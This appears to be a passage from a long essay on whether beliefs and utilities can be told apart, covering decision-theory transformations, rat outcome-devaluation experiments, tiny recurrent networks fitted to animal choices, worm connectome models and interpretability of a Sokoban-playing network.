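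Vladimir Nesov's post *Bayesian utility* (2009), which prompted part of Wei Dai's question, also shows, by a short argument, that different pairs of probabilities and utilities can produce the same ranking of events. Nesov defines Q as the probability of each possibility multiplied by its utility. The expected utility of an event A is then Q(A)/P(A), where Q(A) and P(A) are the totals over all the possibilities in A. Both totals behave like probabilities, and an agent can update both by the same rule when new information arrives. Nothing in the formula requires P to represent the agent's beliefs, so Nesov mixed some of P into Q and some of Q into P without changing the ranking.

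Preferences can still rule out some combinations of probabilities and utilities. Suppose a guest prefers steak to soup, and soup to no dinner, but would rather hear that dinner is "soup or nothing" than that it is "steak or nothing". If all three outcomes are equally likely, no utilities can produce this ranking, because steak would raise the average more than soup. The ranking is possible if soup is much more likely than steak. With probabilities of 0.1 for steak, 0.6 for soup and 0.3 for nothing, and utilities of 3, 2 and 0, "soup or nothing" has an expected utility of 1.2/0.9 = 1.33, while "steak or nothing" has only 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The ranking also fixes the relative probability of two equally desirable events, since the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number.

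Gambles would distinguish the two people with different views of the weather only if we assume that a coin's probabilities stay the same whatever depends on it. Suppose somebody could arrange for a fair coin to decide the weather, with heads bringing sunshine and tails bringing rain. The original person gives this gamble a utility of 2 and is indifferent between it and letting the weather take its course. If heads keeps a probability of 0.5, the transformed person gives the gamble a utility of only 0.5 × 1.33 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.87 and would refuse it. But if we apply Bolker's formula to the coin as well, "heads and sunshine" gets a probability of 0.625, and the transformed person is indifferent too.

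Savage assumes that the probability of a state is the same whichever act the agent chooses. The uniqueness of probabilities in his theory therefore depends on assuming both that utilities don't vary with the state and that probabilities don't vary with the act. Baccelli shows that choices can't test the second assumption either, because probabilities and utilities can both depend on the act in ways that cancel out.

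An example in Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* shows how odd the alternative beliefs can look. A traveller can go left or right. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). If the worlds are equally likely, going left is worth 0.25 and going right −0.25. Demski then rotates a graph of P and Q by 30 degrees, which mixes the two in fixed proportions. Going left is still the better choice. But a traveller who began with no idea which path they would take now gives the golden-city world a probability of about 25% if they go left and about 69% if they go right, as though the choice of path were evidence about the world.

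Demski accepted this as a counterintuitive fact and thought that axioms like Savage's cheat to avoid it. Some readers saw only a mathematical trick. One argued that we should expect many ways of splitting a bare ranking, and that there is no formal reason to call one of the pieces "probability". Another preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning before bringing in utilities. On that view, beliefs serve a purpose besides guiding choices, and evidence about how they serve it could settle how to separate them from utilities when choices alone cannot.

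### Agents that may plan badly

In all these alternative descriptions, the agent still chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Real animals make mistakes, and a modeller who allows for mistakes has to infer the agent's beliefs, its utilities, and how it gets from what it wants to what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this third part the planner. A planner takes a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and returns a policy.

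For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and return the same policy every time. A dog that has stopped barking may hate pain and plan well, want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or love pain and plan as badly as possible. If we change the utility of a bark to −1 and that of pain to 10, and have the dog always take the action with the lowest expected utility, it behaves as before. Bolker's transformations preserve the order of the agent's preferences, but this change does not.

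The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help single out the sensible account of the dog. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Running the shortest program for the sensible account gives the dog's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into a wrapper utility function with a planner that picks whatever scores 1. The wrapper can therefore never be much longer than the sensible account. The account in which the dog loves pain is longer by only two minus signs.

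Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a sensible account of a person will usually be longer than the degenerate ones, since it also has to record which of the person's actions were mistakes. This claim is less secure because program length depends on the programming language, which is why they call their results semi-formal. But the conclusion about preferences needs only the weaker claim that the lengths are close.

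The agent's policy covers every situation, including any possible experiment, so more observation can't separate its reward from its planner. The modeller has to assume something about one or the other. People make such assumptions about dogs without noticing. When a dog yelps and runs from a poker, they assume that it dislikes pain, not that it likes pain and is bad at getting it. If we assume that the dog is reasonably good at getting what it wants, experiments can answer a narrower question, whether it stores what a bark leads to separately from how much it dislikes the result.

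### Changing what an animal wants

Suppose the dog is given a painkiller and learns, away from the gate and without barking, that a jab from the poker no longer hurts. The stranger then returns. If the dog expects a jab after half of its barks but no longer minds jabs, a bark is worth 1 whether or not a jab follows, so the expected-utility model predicts that the dog will bark at once. In the network with one weight, nothing has changed the weight from −4, so the network predicts that the dog will stay silent.

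The network's weight could recover only if the dog barked. If something else provoked the dog into barking and no pain followed, the weight would move 0.49 of the way towards 1, from −4 to −1.55. A second painless bark would bring it to −0.30 and a third to 0.34, and the dog would then bark at strangers again. The account in which the dog now dislikes barking itself also predicts silence on the first trial. So the painkiller test distinguishes timtyler's account of the dog from both of its rivals.

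One can still argue about whether the painkiller changed the dog's utilities or its beliefs. The drug changed a utility if we treat the jab as the outcome of barking, but it changed the belief that jabs hurt if we treat pain as the outcome. The prediction is the same either way, because both descriptions keep the belief that barking brings a jab separate from whatever makes the jab matter.

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment, called outcome devaluation, on rats. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food pellet. A second type arrived whether or not the rats pressed. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters then paired one of the two types with an injection that made the rats sick. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food.

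The lever had to deliver no pellets during the test. Otherwise the rats could have learned from the test itself that pressing now led to something disgusting, and a single weight for pressing would have fallen too. Rats that had become averse to the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had become averse to the free ones. Both groups had been sick, so sickness in general can't explain the difference. The rats had combined two facts learned on separate occasions, that the lever produced this pellet and that this pellet was bad.

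A year later, Adams found that the result depends on practice. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation* (1982), some rats earned food pellets for 100 lever presses and others for 500 before the pellets became unpleasant. Afterwards, the rats with less training pressed less, while those with more training kept pressing at about the usual rate. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. A habit fits SilasBarta's description of a connection from stimulus to action whose strength doesn't separate what the animal expects from what it wants. The same lever press can therefore fit timtyler's description early in training and SilasBarta's later.

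*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the change by proposing that the brain evaluates actions in two ways. A model-based system stores what each action leads to and how good each result is, and uses both to calculate the action's value. A model-free system stores one number for each action, a running estimate of how much reward has followed it.

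Suppose that pressing brings a pellet 80% of the time and a pellet is worth 1. Both systems value a press at 0.8. If the pellet's value drops to −1, the model-based system lowers its value for a press to −0.8 as soon as it recalculates, while the model-free system's stored value stays at 0.8 until the rat presses and gets another pellet. The stored value is ambiguous in the same way as the banana, because a 40% chance of something worth 2 would also give 0.8.

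Daw and colleagues proposed that whichever system is less uncertain controls the action. Early in training, the model-based system makes better use of limited experience. With long training, the stored number becomes reliable, but the model-based system still makes errors when it looks several steps ahead, so the system that uses the stored number takes control. They linked the two systems to different parts of the brain, and pointed to experiments in which rats with damage to one part behaved as though only the other system remained. Because the account was designed to explain findings like Adams's, fitting them supports it less than a successful new prediction would have.

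### A network that passes

Outcome devaluation can't be used to choose between expected-utility models and networks, because a network can produce the same effect. Suppose the dog's network has one more unit, which represents an expected jab. The stranger excites the bark unit with weight 1 and the new unit with weight 0.5, and the new unit inhibits the bark unit with weight −10. The total input to the bark unit is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so the dog is silent. If a painkiller blocks the inhibiting connection, the total rises to 1 and the dog barks without any new learning.

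SilasBarta's claim that weights don't distinguish "barking brings a jab" from "barking isn't so good" is therefore true of the smallest network but not of a slightly larger one. In the larger network, jabs at the gate would change the 0.5, and the drug changes the effect of the −10. The experiment can show that an animal keeps two quantities separate, but not how large either is, because weights of 0.25 and −20 would produce the same silence and the same response to the drug. To measure the quantities, an experimenter would need other situations that involve only one of them, such as a choice between a jab and the loss of a meal.

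One commenter in the 2009 thread suggested that an animal might keep beliefs separate from values because it can then use the same belief in many different plans, whereas a bundle of belief and value is useful in only one. A dog that knows there is water behind the barn can use that knowledge when it is thirsty and ignore it when it is not. If it had learned only a tendency to go behind the barn, it would have to relearn that tendency whenever its needs changed. The same commenter thought that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack the separation because its benefits wouldn't justify the extra machinery. Another commenter suggested that separation saves work for agents that already calculate, because an agent with a separate utility function has to update only one quantity when it gets new information, while an agent using Nesov's pair of probability-like quantities has to update both.

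### The spring

At the other extreme from the model-based rat is the weight on a spring that another commenter described. A spring pulls the weight back with a force

*F* = −*k*(*x* − *x*₀)

where *x* is the weight's position, *x*₀ is its resting position and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. In the commenter's view, this one force served as both belief and value.

Trying to devalue the spring's goal confirms that it has no separate belief and utility. Suppose the weight is 3 centimetres below its resting position, and we lower the top of the spring until the force disappears. We could say that the spring now wants the weight to be lower, or that its belief about where the weight is has changed. Both descriptions make the same predictions, because the force depends only on the difference between *x* and *x*₀. Doubling the stiffness is just as ambiguous, since it could mean a stronger desire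 or a belief that the weight is twice as far from its resting position.

The commenter wanted to know where the distinction between beliefs and utilities begins on the way from a spring to an intelligent agent. A thermostat is already partway there. Like the spring's, its behaviour depends only on a difference, in this case between the reading and the setting, but the sensor and the dial are separate parts. Somebody can turn the dial without touching the sensor, or hold a match to the sensor to give it a false reading. The overtrained rat is in some ways more like the spring than the thermostat is. The distinction therefore depends on whether a system contains two things that can vary independently, and doesn't closely track intelligence.

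The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that much of cognition might resemble a device like the spring. His example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* was the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and close the valve that supplies the steam. The angle of the arms both depends on the engine's speed and controls it, and van Gelder thought that calling the angle a representation of the speed explained nothing. The governor is a plausible model of how an animal keeps its balance, but it would fail the lever experiment because its arms can't combine two facts learned on different days.

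### Whether brains contain beliefs at all

Paul Churchland went beyond the question of where to draw the line between beliefs and desires, and expected neuroscience to discard both. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he treated everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory, "folk psychology", that people use to predict one another. Assessing it as he would any other theory, he argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how learning works, has hardly changed since the ancient Greeks, and fits poorly with what the other sciences have found about the body.

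The commenter who brought Churchland into the thread did not find the paper very convincing. A common objection is that the theory predicts everyday behaviour well. Someone who says they will catch the ten o'clock train usually turns up, and no neuroscientist can yet predict that from the person's brain. Churchland could answer that a false theory may still predict well within a narrow range.

The rat experiments provide limited evidence in this dispute. A moderately trained rat combines "the lever gives this pellet" with "this pellet is bad" just as folk psychology would suggest, which would be surprising if folk psychology were as wrong as the theory of phlogiston. The experiments support a separation between two kinds of stored information. They don't show that the rat has anything like a sentence in its head, and sentence-like beliefs were Churchland's main target.

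The same point answers one of SilasBarta's worries about the dog. An expected-utility model requires a number for how likely a jab is. A unit whose activity rises when a jab is likely would supply that number, and the dog could have such a unit without an abstract concept of causation.

### Goals made of the same concepts as beliefs

In the more recent *On Goal-Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo keeps the concepts of beliefs and goals but doubts that a goal is a utility function. He suggests that a goal is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. An agent can then compare its goal directly with its beliefs and act to reduce the difference between them. The idea comes from predictive processing, a theory of the brain that treats both beliefs and goals as predictions, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals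 mainly predicting actions.

Ngo's example is an architect with a cathedral in mind. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, so it usually depends on simple features such as how much of each good a person consumes. The architect instead has a detailed idea of how one building should fit together, and may not be able to say how good a quite different cathedral would be. Ngo calls this view inchoate and admits not knowing exactly what a world-model is.

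One reader welcomed the proposal and compared a goal-model to a computer program and a utility function to a table of the program's inputs and outputs. Two programs can produce the same table in different ways, and the table doesn't show how either would behave if its parts changed. If somebody discovers that something they valued doesn't exist, the structure of the goal may help them work out what to value instead. On this view, one can often derive at least part of a utility function from a goal-model, but not the reverse.

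Another reader gave the decision transformer as a working example. It is a model trained to predict what happens in records of behaviour. To use it as an agent, a programmer specifies that the record ends in success and carries out the action the model predicts. No part of the model is a utility function, and it may not be able to output the probability of success. It often performs well, but it doesn't distinguish actions that cause success from actions that merely accompany it. Suppose most quiet dogs live in homes without pokers. A decision transformer trained on the dogs' records, with a day without pain specified as the outcome, would predict silence even in a house where keeping quiet doesn't prevent a jab.

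Sharing concepts doesn't make goals and beliefs inseparable. In the formula for expected utility, the probabilities and the utilities apply to the same outcomes, so a dog can use one idea of the poker both to expect it and to dread it. The harder problem for a goal-model is risk. Ngo thinks that whether some chance of one cathedral is worth a different chance of another is the wrong question to ask the architect. But the dog at the gate faces the same kind of choice whenever a stranger appears. It barks when the chance of pain is 2% and doesn't when the chance is 50%. A picture of a day without pokers doesn't determine at what probability between the two it should stop barking.

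## Whether a network's weights can be understood

The dog's larger network represents the chance of a jab separately from its effect, but we know that only because we chose its three weights and said what each unit stood for. Someone given only the weights 1, 0.5 and −10 and a diagram of the connections would have to work out that separation. According to timtyler, networks are notoriously hard to understand. SilasBarta replied that a very small one is far from "opaque and incomprehensible".

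### What counts as understanding

Wang and colleagues, who built the hybrid models of travel choices, point out that "interpretability" has no settled definition. It can mean that a person can easily simulate the model in their head. It can also mean that the model comes close to the real process behind people's choices, though such a model could still be impossible for anyone to understand. It can also mean that each part of the model stands for something we can name, or that we can say what would change the model's output. These last two meanings matter for the dog.

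Anyone can calculate the one-weight dog's behavior by hand. A stranger at the gate contributes 1 × −4, so the total is below 0 and the dog stays silent. It is also easy to work out that more than 4 of extra input, or three painless barks, would make the dog bark again. The weight itself is harder to interpret because it combines what the dog expects with how much it minds.

The utilities of 1 for a bark and −10 for pain have clear meanings, and once we add the dog's beliefs, the calculation takes only one line because the dog's problem is small. The utilities in chess are also easy to understand, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, but nobody can work out the best opening move from them by hand. An observer can use them to see what a player is after, as timtyler said, but can't use them to predict the player's next move.

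A wrapper utility function is even less informative to an observer, and is as hard to understand as the agent it copies. A person who can't follow a network with a million weights can't follow its wrapper either, so rewriting a model as a utility function doesn't by itself make it easier to understand.

Typical expected-utility and neural-network models do differ in how easily they can be understood, partly because of their size. According to Wang and colleagues, the utility functions in travel research often have fewer than ten parameters, while those in a deep network can have millions. A fairer test of SilasBarta's reply would use small networks that describe real behaviour.

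### Networks with one to four units

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted such networks to the choices of animals and people learning where to find rewards. They used eight existing datasets from six tasks. In the simplest task, two monkeys chose repeatedly between two options. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swapped without warning at some point in each block of 80 choices.

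In the two-stage task, rats and mice chose between two actions, each of which usually led to one of two situations and occasionally to the other. The situations gave rewards at different rates, and these rates sometimes swapped. In a harder version for mice, the usual results of the two actions sometimes swapped too. Nearly 3,900 people did three related tasks, with three options, four options, or two choices in a row.

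The network receives the last action, the situation it led to, and whether a reward followed. Each unit stores one number, *h*, and updates it by the rule

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *z* × *h*<sub>old</sub> + (1 − *z*) × *n*

Here *n* is a candidate value that the unit calculates from the inputs and the stored numbers, and *z*, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old value *h* remains. If *h* is 0.5, *n* is −1 and *z* is 0.9, the new value is 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. The unit recalculates *z* each time, so it can keep the old value after some outcomes and replace it after others. A final step converts the stored numbers into a probability for each action.

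The team compared these networks with more than 30 standard learning models. Many of them use the formula

Q<sub>new</sub> = Q<sub>old</sub> + α × (reward − Q<sub>old</sub>)

where Q is the value of an action and α is the learning rate. The barking dog's weight followed the same kind of rule when it moved a fixed fraction of the way towards each outcome. Other models are Bayesian and keep track of the probability that a particular option is currently the better one.

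The team tested the models on choices it had not used to fit them. Networks always predicted the animals' choices best. Two units were enough for the monkeys and rats, and four were enough for the mice in the hardest task. Larger networks did no better. For people, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, but networks with two to four units still predicted better than standard models that tracked the same number of quantities.

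These networks store few numbers but have many weights. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 free parameters, while the standard models have 2 to 10. Ji-An and colleagues found that the extra flexibility needed 500 to 3,000 choices per subject to improve predictions, and that the standard models predicted better with less data. Some of the improvements were small. The team reduced the data needed by training a large network on many subjects and then training a small one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. For one mouse, this cut the requirement from 3,000 choices to 350, still far more than the dog's forty encounters at the gate.

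### Reading a strategy from the dynamics

Forty weights are too many to interpret one at a time, so Ji-An and colleagues instead plotted how each outcome changes the animal's preference. They measured preference by

L = log(P(first option) / P(second option))

which is 0 when both options are equally likely and about 1.1 when the first has a probability of 75%. In a one-unit network, L captures everything the network has stored. The monkeys' task has only four possible outcomes, because the monkey picks one of two options and either gets a reward or doesn't. Four curves, each showing how much one outcome changes L from any starting point, therefore describe the whole network. With this graph, a person can run the network by hand.

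The curves also differ between strategies. Suppose a monkey has no preference, picks the first option and gets nothing. A simple value learner with a Q of 0 stays at 0. A Bayesian learner that knows the reward probabilities are 70% and 30% lowers the probability that the first option is better from 50% to 30%, just as it would if it had picked the second option and got a reward. Now suppose the monkey strongly prefers the first option but tries the second and gets a reward. The value learner's preference changes a lot, because the reward is far from the value it had stored for that option. The Bayesian learner's preference changes little. If it was 95% sure that the first option was better, it is still 89% sure, ignoring the chance that the options have just swapped.

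In the one-unit network for one monkey, unrewarded choices moved the preference towards indifference and surprising rewards moved it a long way. The monkey's behaviour was therefore closer to the value learner's. But the network also had features that none of the standard models have. For example, its curves were bent where the value learner's were straight, which suggests the learning rate depends on how strong the preference already is.

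For a two-unit network, the team drew arrows on a plane whose axes were the network's two stored numbers. For this monkey, the numbers behaved like values for the two options. After an unrewarded choice, a standard value learner moves the chosen option's value towards 0, but this network moves it towards the other option's value. Suppose the options have values of 0.8 and 0.4, and the monkey gets no reward from the better one. If each rule moves the value halfway to its target, the standard rule lowers 0.8 to 0.4, while the network's rule lowers it only to 0.6.

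The team then added this rule to an ordinary value-learning model. The revised model predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with conventional forgetting, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the team had interpreted the network correctly, and it gave them a new, simpler model. Strangely, the rule implies that if the monkey gets nothing from the worse option, the value of that option rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Under this rule, a lack of reward can weaken a preference but never reverse it.

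In the two-stage task, when a rat's action led to the less usual situation and the rat got a reward there, the outcome pushed the network towards indifference between the two actions. None of the standard models did this. The effect also appeared in several mice, and animals that showed it more strongly tended to do better at the task.

Larger networks are harder to understand. For networks with more than two units, the team summarised the changes with linear equations, which only approximate what the network does. The networks that best modelled people all had at least five units, so this limitation applies to them.

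The monkeys' networks don't store belief and utility separately. The one-unit network stores a single number for how strongly the monkey prefers one option over the other. The two-unit network stores a number for each option that combines how likely a reward is with how much the monkey wants it. The tasks couldn't have revealed a separation, because none of them included outcome devaluation. The networks are also as-if models, like timtyler's utility functions, because Ji-An and colleagues fitted them to the monkeys' choices, not their brain activity.

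The same method did find something like a belief in an artificial network that the team trained to maximize reward in the two-stage task. The network's curves looked much more like those of a Bayesian learner than those of an agent that plans ahead using a model of where each action leads, which is how earlier researchers had thought such networks work. A Bayesian learner stores the probability that one situation currently gives more reward than the other.

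### The worm's wiring diagram

SilasBarta wanted a model whose parts correspond to the animal's hardware. Biologists published a map of that hardware for *C. elegans* in 1986, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that a major gap remained in the connections of the neurons along the worm's ventral cord. The map is now almost complete, but nobody can calculate what a worm will do from the map alone. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

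One reason is that the diagram shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they make, but not the weights. A map of the dog's larger network would show that the stranger unit connects to the bark unit and the jab unit, and that the jab unit connects to the bark unit. The map would be the same whether the weight from the jab unit to the bark unit was −10, −1 or 10. With a weight of −10, the bark unit's total is −4 and the dog is silent. With a weight of −1 the total is 0.5, and with a weight of 10 it is 6, so in both cases the dog barks.

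Biologists can estimate the sign of some of the worm's connections from the genes that each neuron expresses. According to *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026), one set of predictions gives a sign for 1,740 connections and leaves another 1,864 unknown or complex. A complex connection can both excite and inhibit. Even if each of the 1,864 had a single sign, there would be 2<sup>1864</sup> ways to assign the signs, a number with 562 digits.

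Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how signals travel between a worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, activated one neuron at a time, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment, using the number of contacts between two neurons as the strength of their connection and gene expression to estimate its sign. Assuming the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate than the simulation.

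Missing signs and strengths explain only part of this. When the team chose the signs and strengths that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections, the match improved but was still poor. The wiring diagram also doesn't show signals sent by chemicals that drift from one neuron to another without passing through a synapse. Activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it has no direct connection to. In mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally, the responses were weaker or absent.

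Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons respond over time. The experimenters had also immobilised the worms, which belonged to an engineered strain that is less active than normal. Still, the measured signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring diagram did.

Recent models fill in the missing numbers by fitting them to data. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled 15 neurons that help control whether a worm crawls forwards or backwards. The activity *x*<sub>i</sub> of each neuron changes over time according to

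τ d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + β Σ W<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>) + Σ A<sub>ij</sub> σ(*x*<sub>j</sub>)

The first term describes how the neuron, on its own, settles at either a high or a low level of activity. The second covers electrical connections, which pull the activity of two neurons together. The third covers chemical synapses, through which neuron *j* affects neuron *i* only when *x*<sub>j</sub> is above 0. The constant τ sets the speed of the changes, and β sets the importance of the electrical connections.

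The wiring diagram determines the electrical weights W<sub>ij</sub> and which of the synaptic weights A<sub>ij</sub> are zero. Morrison and Young estimated the signs and sizes of the remaining synaptic weights from 22 recordings of worm brains. Their model switches between forward and backward states irregularly, much as real worms do. But it needs the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, so it can't calculate a worm's response from a smell alone.

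Other models also simulate the worm's body. Morrison and Young describe BAAIWorm, in which a detailed neural network controls simulated muscles to move the worm realistically towards an attractive target. Machine learning set many of its parameters. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion*, published in 2025, also used optimisation to find unknown parameters for a whole-body model. The review *Connectomes* calls a simulation based on a wiring diagram "a twin of the wiring", because it runs under assumed dynamics and leaves out much of what changes in a living brain.

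Nobody knows all the worm's weights, so none of this shows that a network is incomprehensible once its weights are known. These models also haven't identified a separate belief or utility. Morrison and Young could roughly sort the input neurons into those that promote forward movement and those that promote reversals. But, as with the dog's single weight, knowing which action a neuron promotes isn't enough to separate what the worm expects from what it wants.

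### A network that plays Sokoban

Anybody who has an artificial network's program can read every weight, so the only remaining problem is understanding them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers didn't give it a model of how boxes move or a procedure for looking ahead.

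Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the eight-by-eight grid and updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues suspected that these numbers might encode a plan. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. In both cases the answer is up, down, left, right or never.

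They trained linear probes to find these facts. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers by a set of weights for each answer, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest total. The probes' predictions about later moves were far more accurate than those of a probe given only the current state of the board. The information therefore came from the network's calculations and not just from the probe.

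When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the arrows predicted the player's later behavior better.

A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They designed puzzles in which the player normally took a short route instead of a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the stored numbers on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. The table compares how often the player solved the puzzle by the long route after this change and after adding random numbers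 of similar size.

| Route changed | Numbers added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest for the player's route. Results for random numbers varied widely between sets, and the probe's advantage for boxes was fairly modest in the first layer. But the changes had the effects the researchers expected from their interpretation, and in their examples the decoded plans also switched to the long route.

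Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of a similar Sokoban network. They could often read a plan without a probe. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which is a map of the whole board. Some channels are active wherever a box will move in a particular direction. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, they labelled 59 as storing paths and 16 as storing other information, such as the next move or the positions of targets. They couldn't interpret the remaining 21.

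To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. The network's success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The team could also explain how some of the weights build a plan. If the channel for "right" is active at one square, a group of weights activates it at the next square to the right, where a box would be after a push. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along a path until they remove a route that leads nowhere. When two routes compete, other weights let the more active route suppress the less active one.

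Because the researchers understood this mechanism, they could work out how to change the network's behaviour. The network had trained on ten-by-ten boards, and its long paths tended to fade on a much larger board. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a forty-by-forty puzzle. Nobody could realistically run this network by hand, but the researchers can name most of its channels and predict the effects of some changes to its weights. Several teams spent years getting this far with a network that plays one simple game.

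The weights that extend paths contain something like beliefs, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. The activity in the path channels partly resembles a utility. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network generally follows the path with the higher activity. But during training, the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so if the activity represented total reward, it would be lower for longer paths, and it isn't. The network usually takes shorter routes because it builds paths a few squares at a time, and a short path connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this discovery to make the network take the longer of two routes.

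The network therefore behaves as though it dislikes extra steps, but its path channels don't store that dislike. It stores the positions of the targets separately from the weights that encode the effects of a push, so its goals are partly separate from what it has learned about its actions. A Sokoban version of outcome devaluation could test this further. Partway through a game, an experimenter could suppress the activity that marks one target, leave the other weights and channels alone, and see whether the planned paths to that target disappear without further training.

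## The cost of calculating expected utility exactly

The Sokoban network makes the same number of updates before every move, however difficult the puzzle is. A procedure that adds up the probability-weighted utilities of every possible outcome has no such limit, because its running time depends on how many outcomes there are. SilasBarta's last argument against expected-utility models rests on this difference. It has four steps:

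1. The dog barks within a fraction of a second of noticing the stranger.
2. An exact calculation of expected utilities, with no human insight to narrow down the possibilities, would take far longer.
3. So the dog doesn't calculate expected utilities.
4. So an expected-utility model of the dog is unrealistic.

Nobody in the thread measured how long a dog takes, but the first part of the argument is hard to dispute. If a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds to respond to its inputs, half a second allows only about 100 steps in a row. But many neurons can work at once, so the total amount of calculation can be much larger.

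The second step fails for the toy dog because calculating its expected utility, 1 − 10*p*, takes only one multiplication and one subtraction. A single unit in a network can calculate an expected utility in one step if its incoming signals are probabilities and its weights are utilities. For a more realistic dog, exact calculation may take too long, depending on how many things matter to the dog and how they combine.

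### Twenty features and five steps

Suppose twenty yes-or-no features matter to the dog, such as whether the stranger has a poker, whether the gate is open and whether the owner is at home. They can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 ways. If the utility of each combination is unrelated to the others, calculating the expected utility of one action exactly requires multiplying every combination's utility by its probability. At 5 milliseconds per multiplication, one after another, this would take about 87 minutes.

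If the dog's utility is instead a sum with a separate term *u*<sub>i</sub> for each feature, the calculation shrinks to

EU(*a*) = Σ P(feature *i* | *a*) × *u*<sub>i</sub>

which has only twenty terms. The features don't have to be independent of one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Suppose a bark brings a jab (−10) half the time and praise from the owner (2) half the time. Its expected utility is −5 + 1 = −4, whether the praise usually comes with the jab or instead of it. Some features do interact, as when a poker matters only if the gate is open. But twenty features form just 190 pairs, so a utility function with a term for every feature and every pair has at most 210 terms.

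Planning ahead adds to the computation. Suppose the dog acts five times, choosing each time between barking and silence, and sees after each action whether the stranger has come closer. A policy must give an action for every sequence of observations. There is one such sequence before the first action (the empty one), two before the second, then 4, 8 and 16, making 31 in total. The dog therefore has 2<sup>31</sup> policies to compare, more than two billion.

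Dynamic programming finds the exact best policy without comparing every policy. Two actions and two observations give four branches at each step, so five steps produce a tree with 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 leaves. The method starts at the leaves. At each of the 256 points where the dog takes its last action, it averages over the two possible observations for each action, compares the two actions, and keeps the value of the better one. It then does the same at the 64 points before those, and so on back to the start, making 341 comparisons in total. The method relies on Independence, the condition from Wei Dai's post, which here means that what the dog should do if the stranger comes closer doesn't depend on what it would have done if he had backed away.

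The tree still grows quickly. Ten steps give 1,048,576 leaves and twenty give about 1.1 trillion. The calculation stays small if the dog can always see which of a few situations it is in and nothing else about the past matters. With ten situations, two actions and twenty steps, the dog needs one value for each situation at each step, and finding them all takes at most 10 × 2 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 multiplications.

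### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theory describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the growth is polynomial, like *n*², and intractable if it is exponential, like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. When *n* is 60, *n*² is 3,600 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is more than a billion billion.

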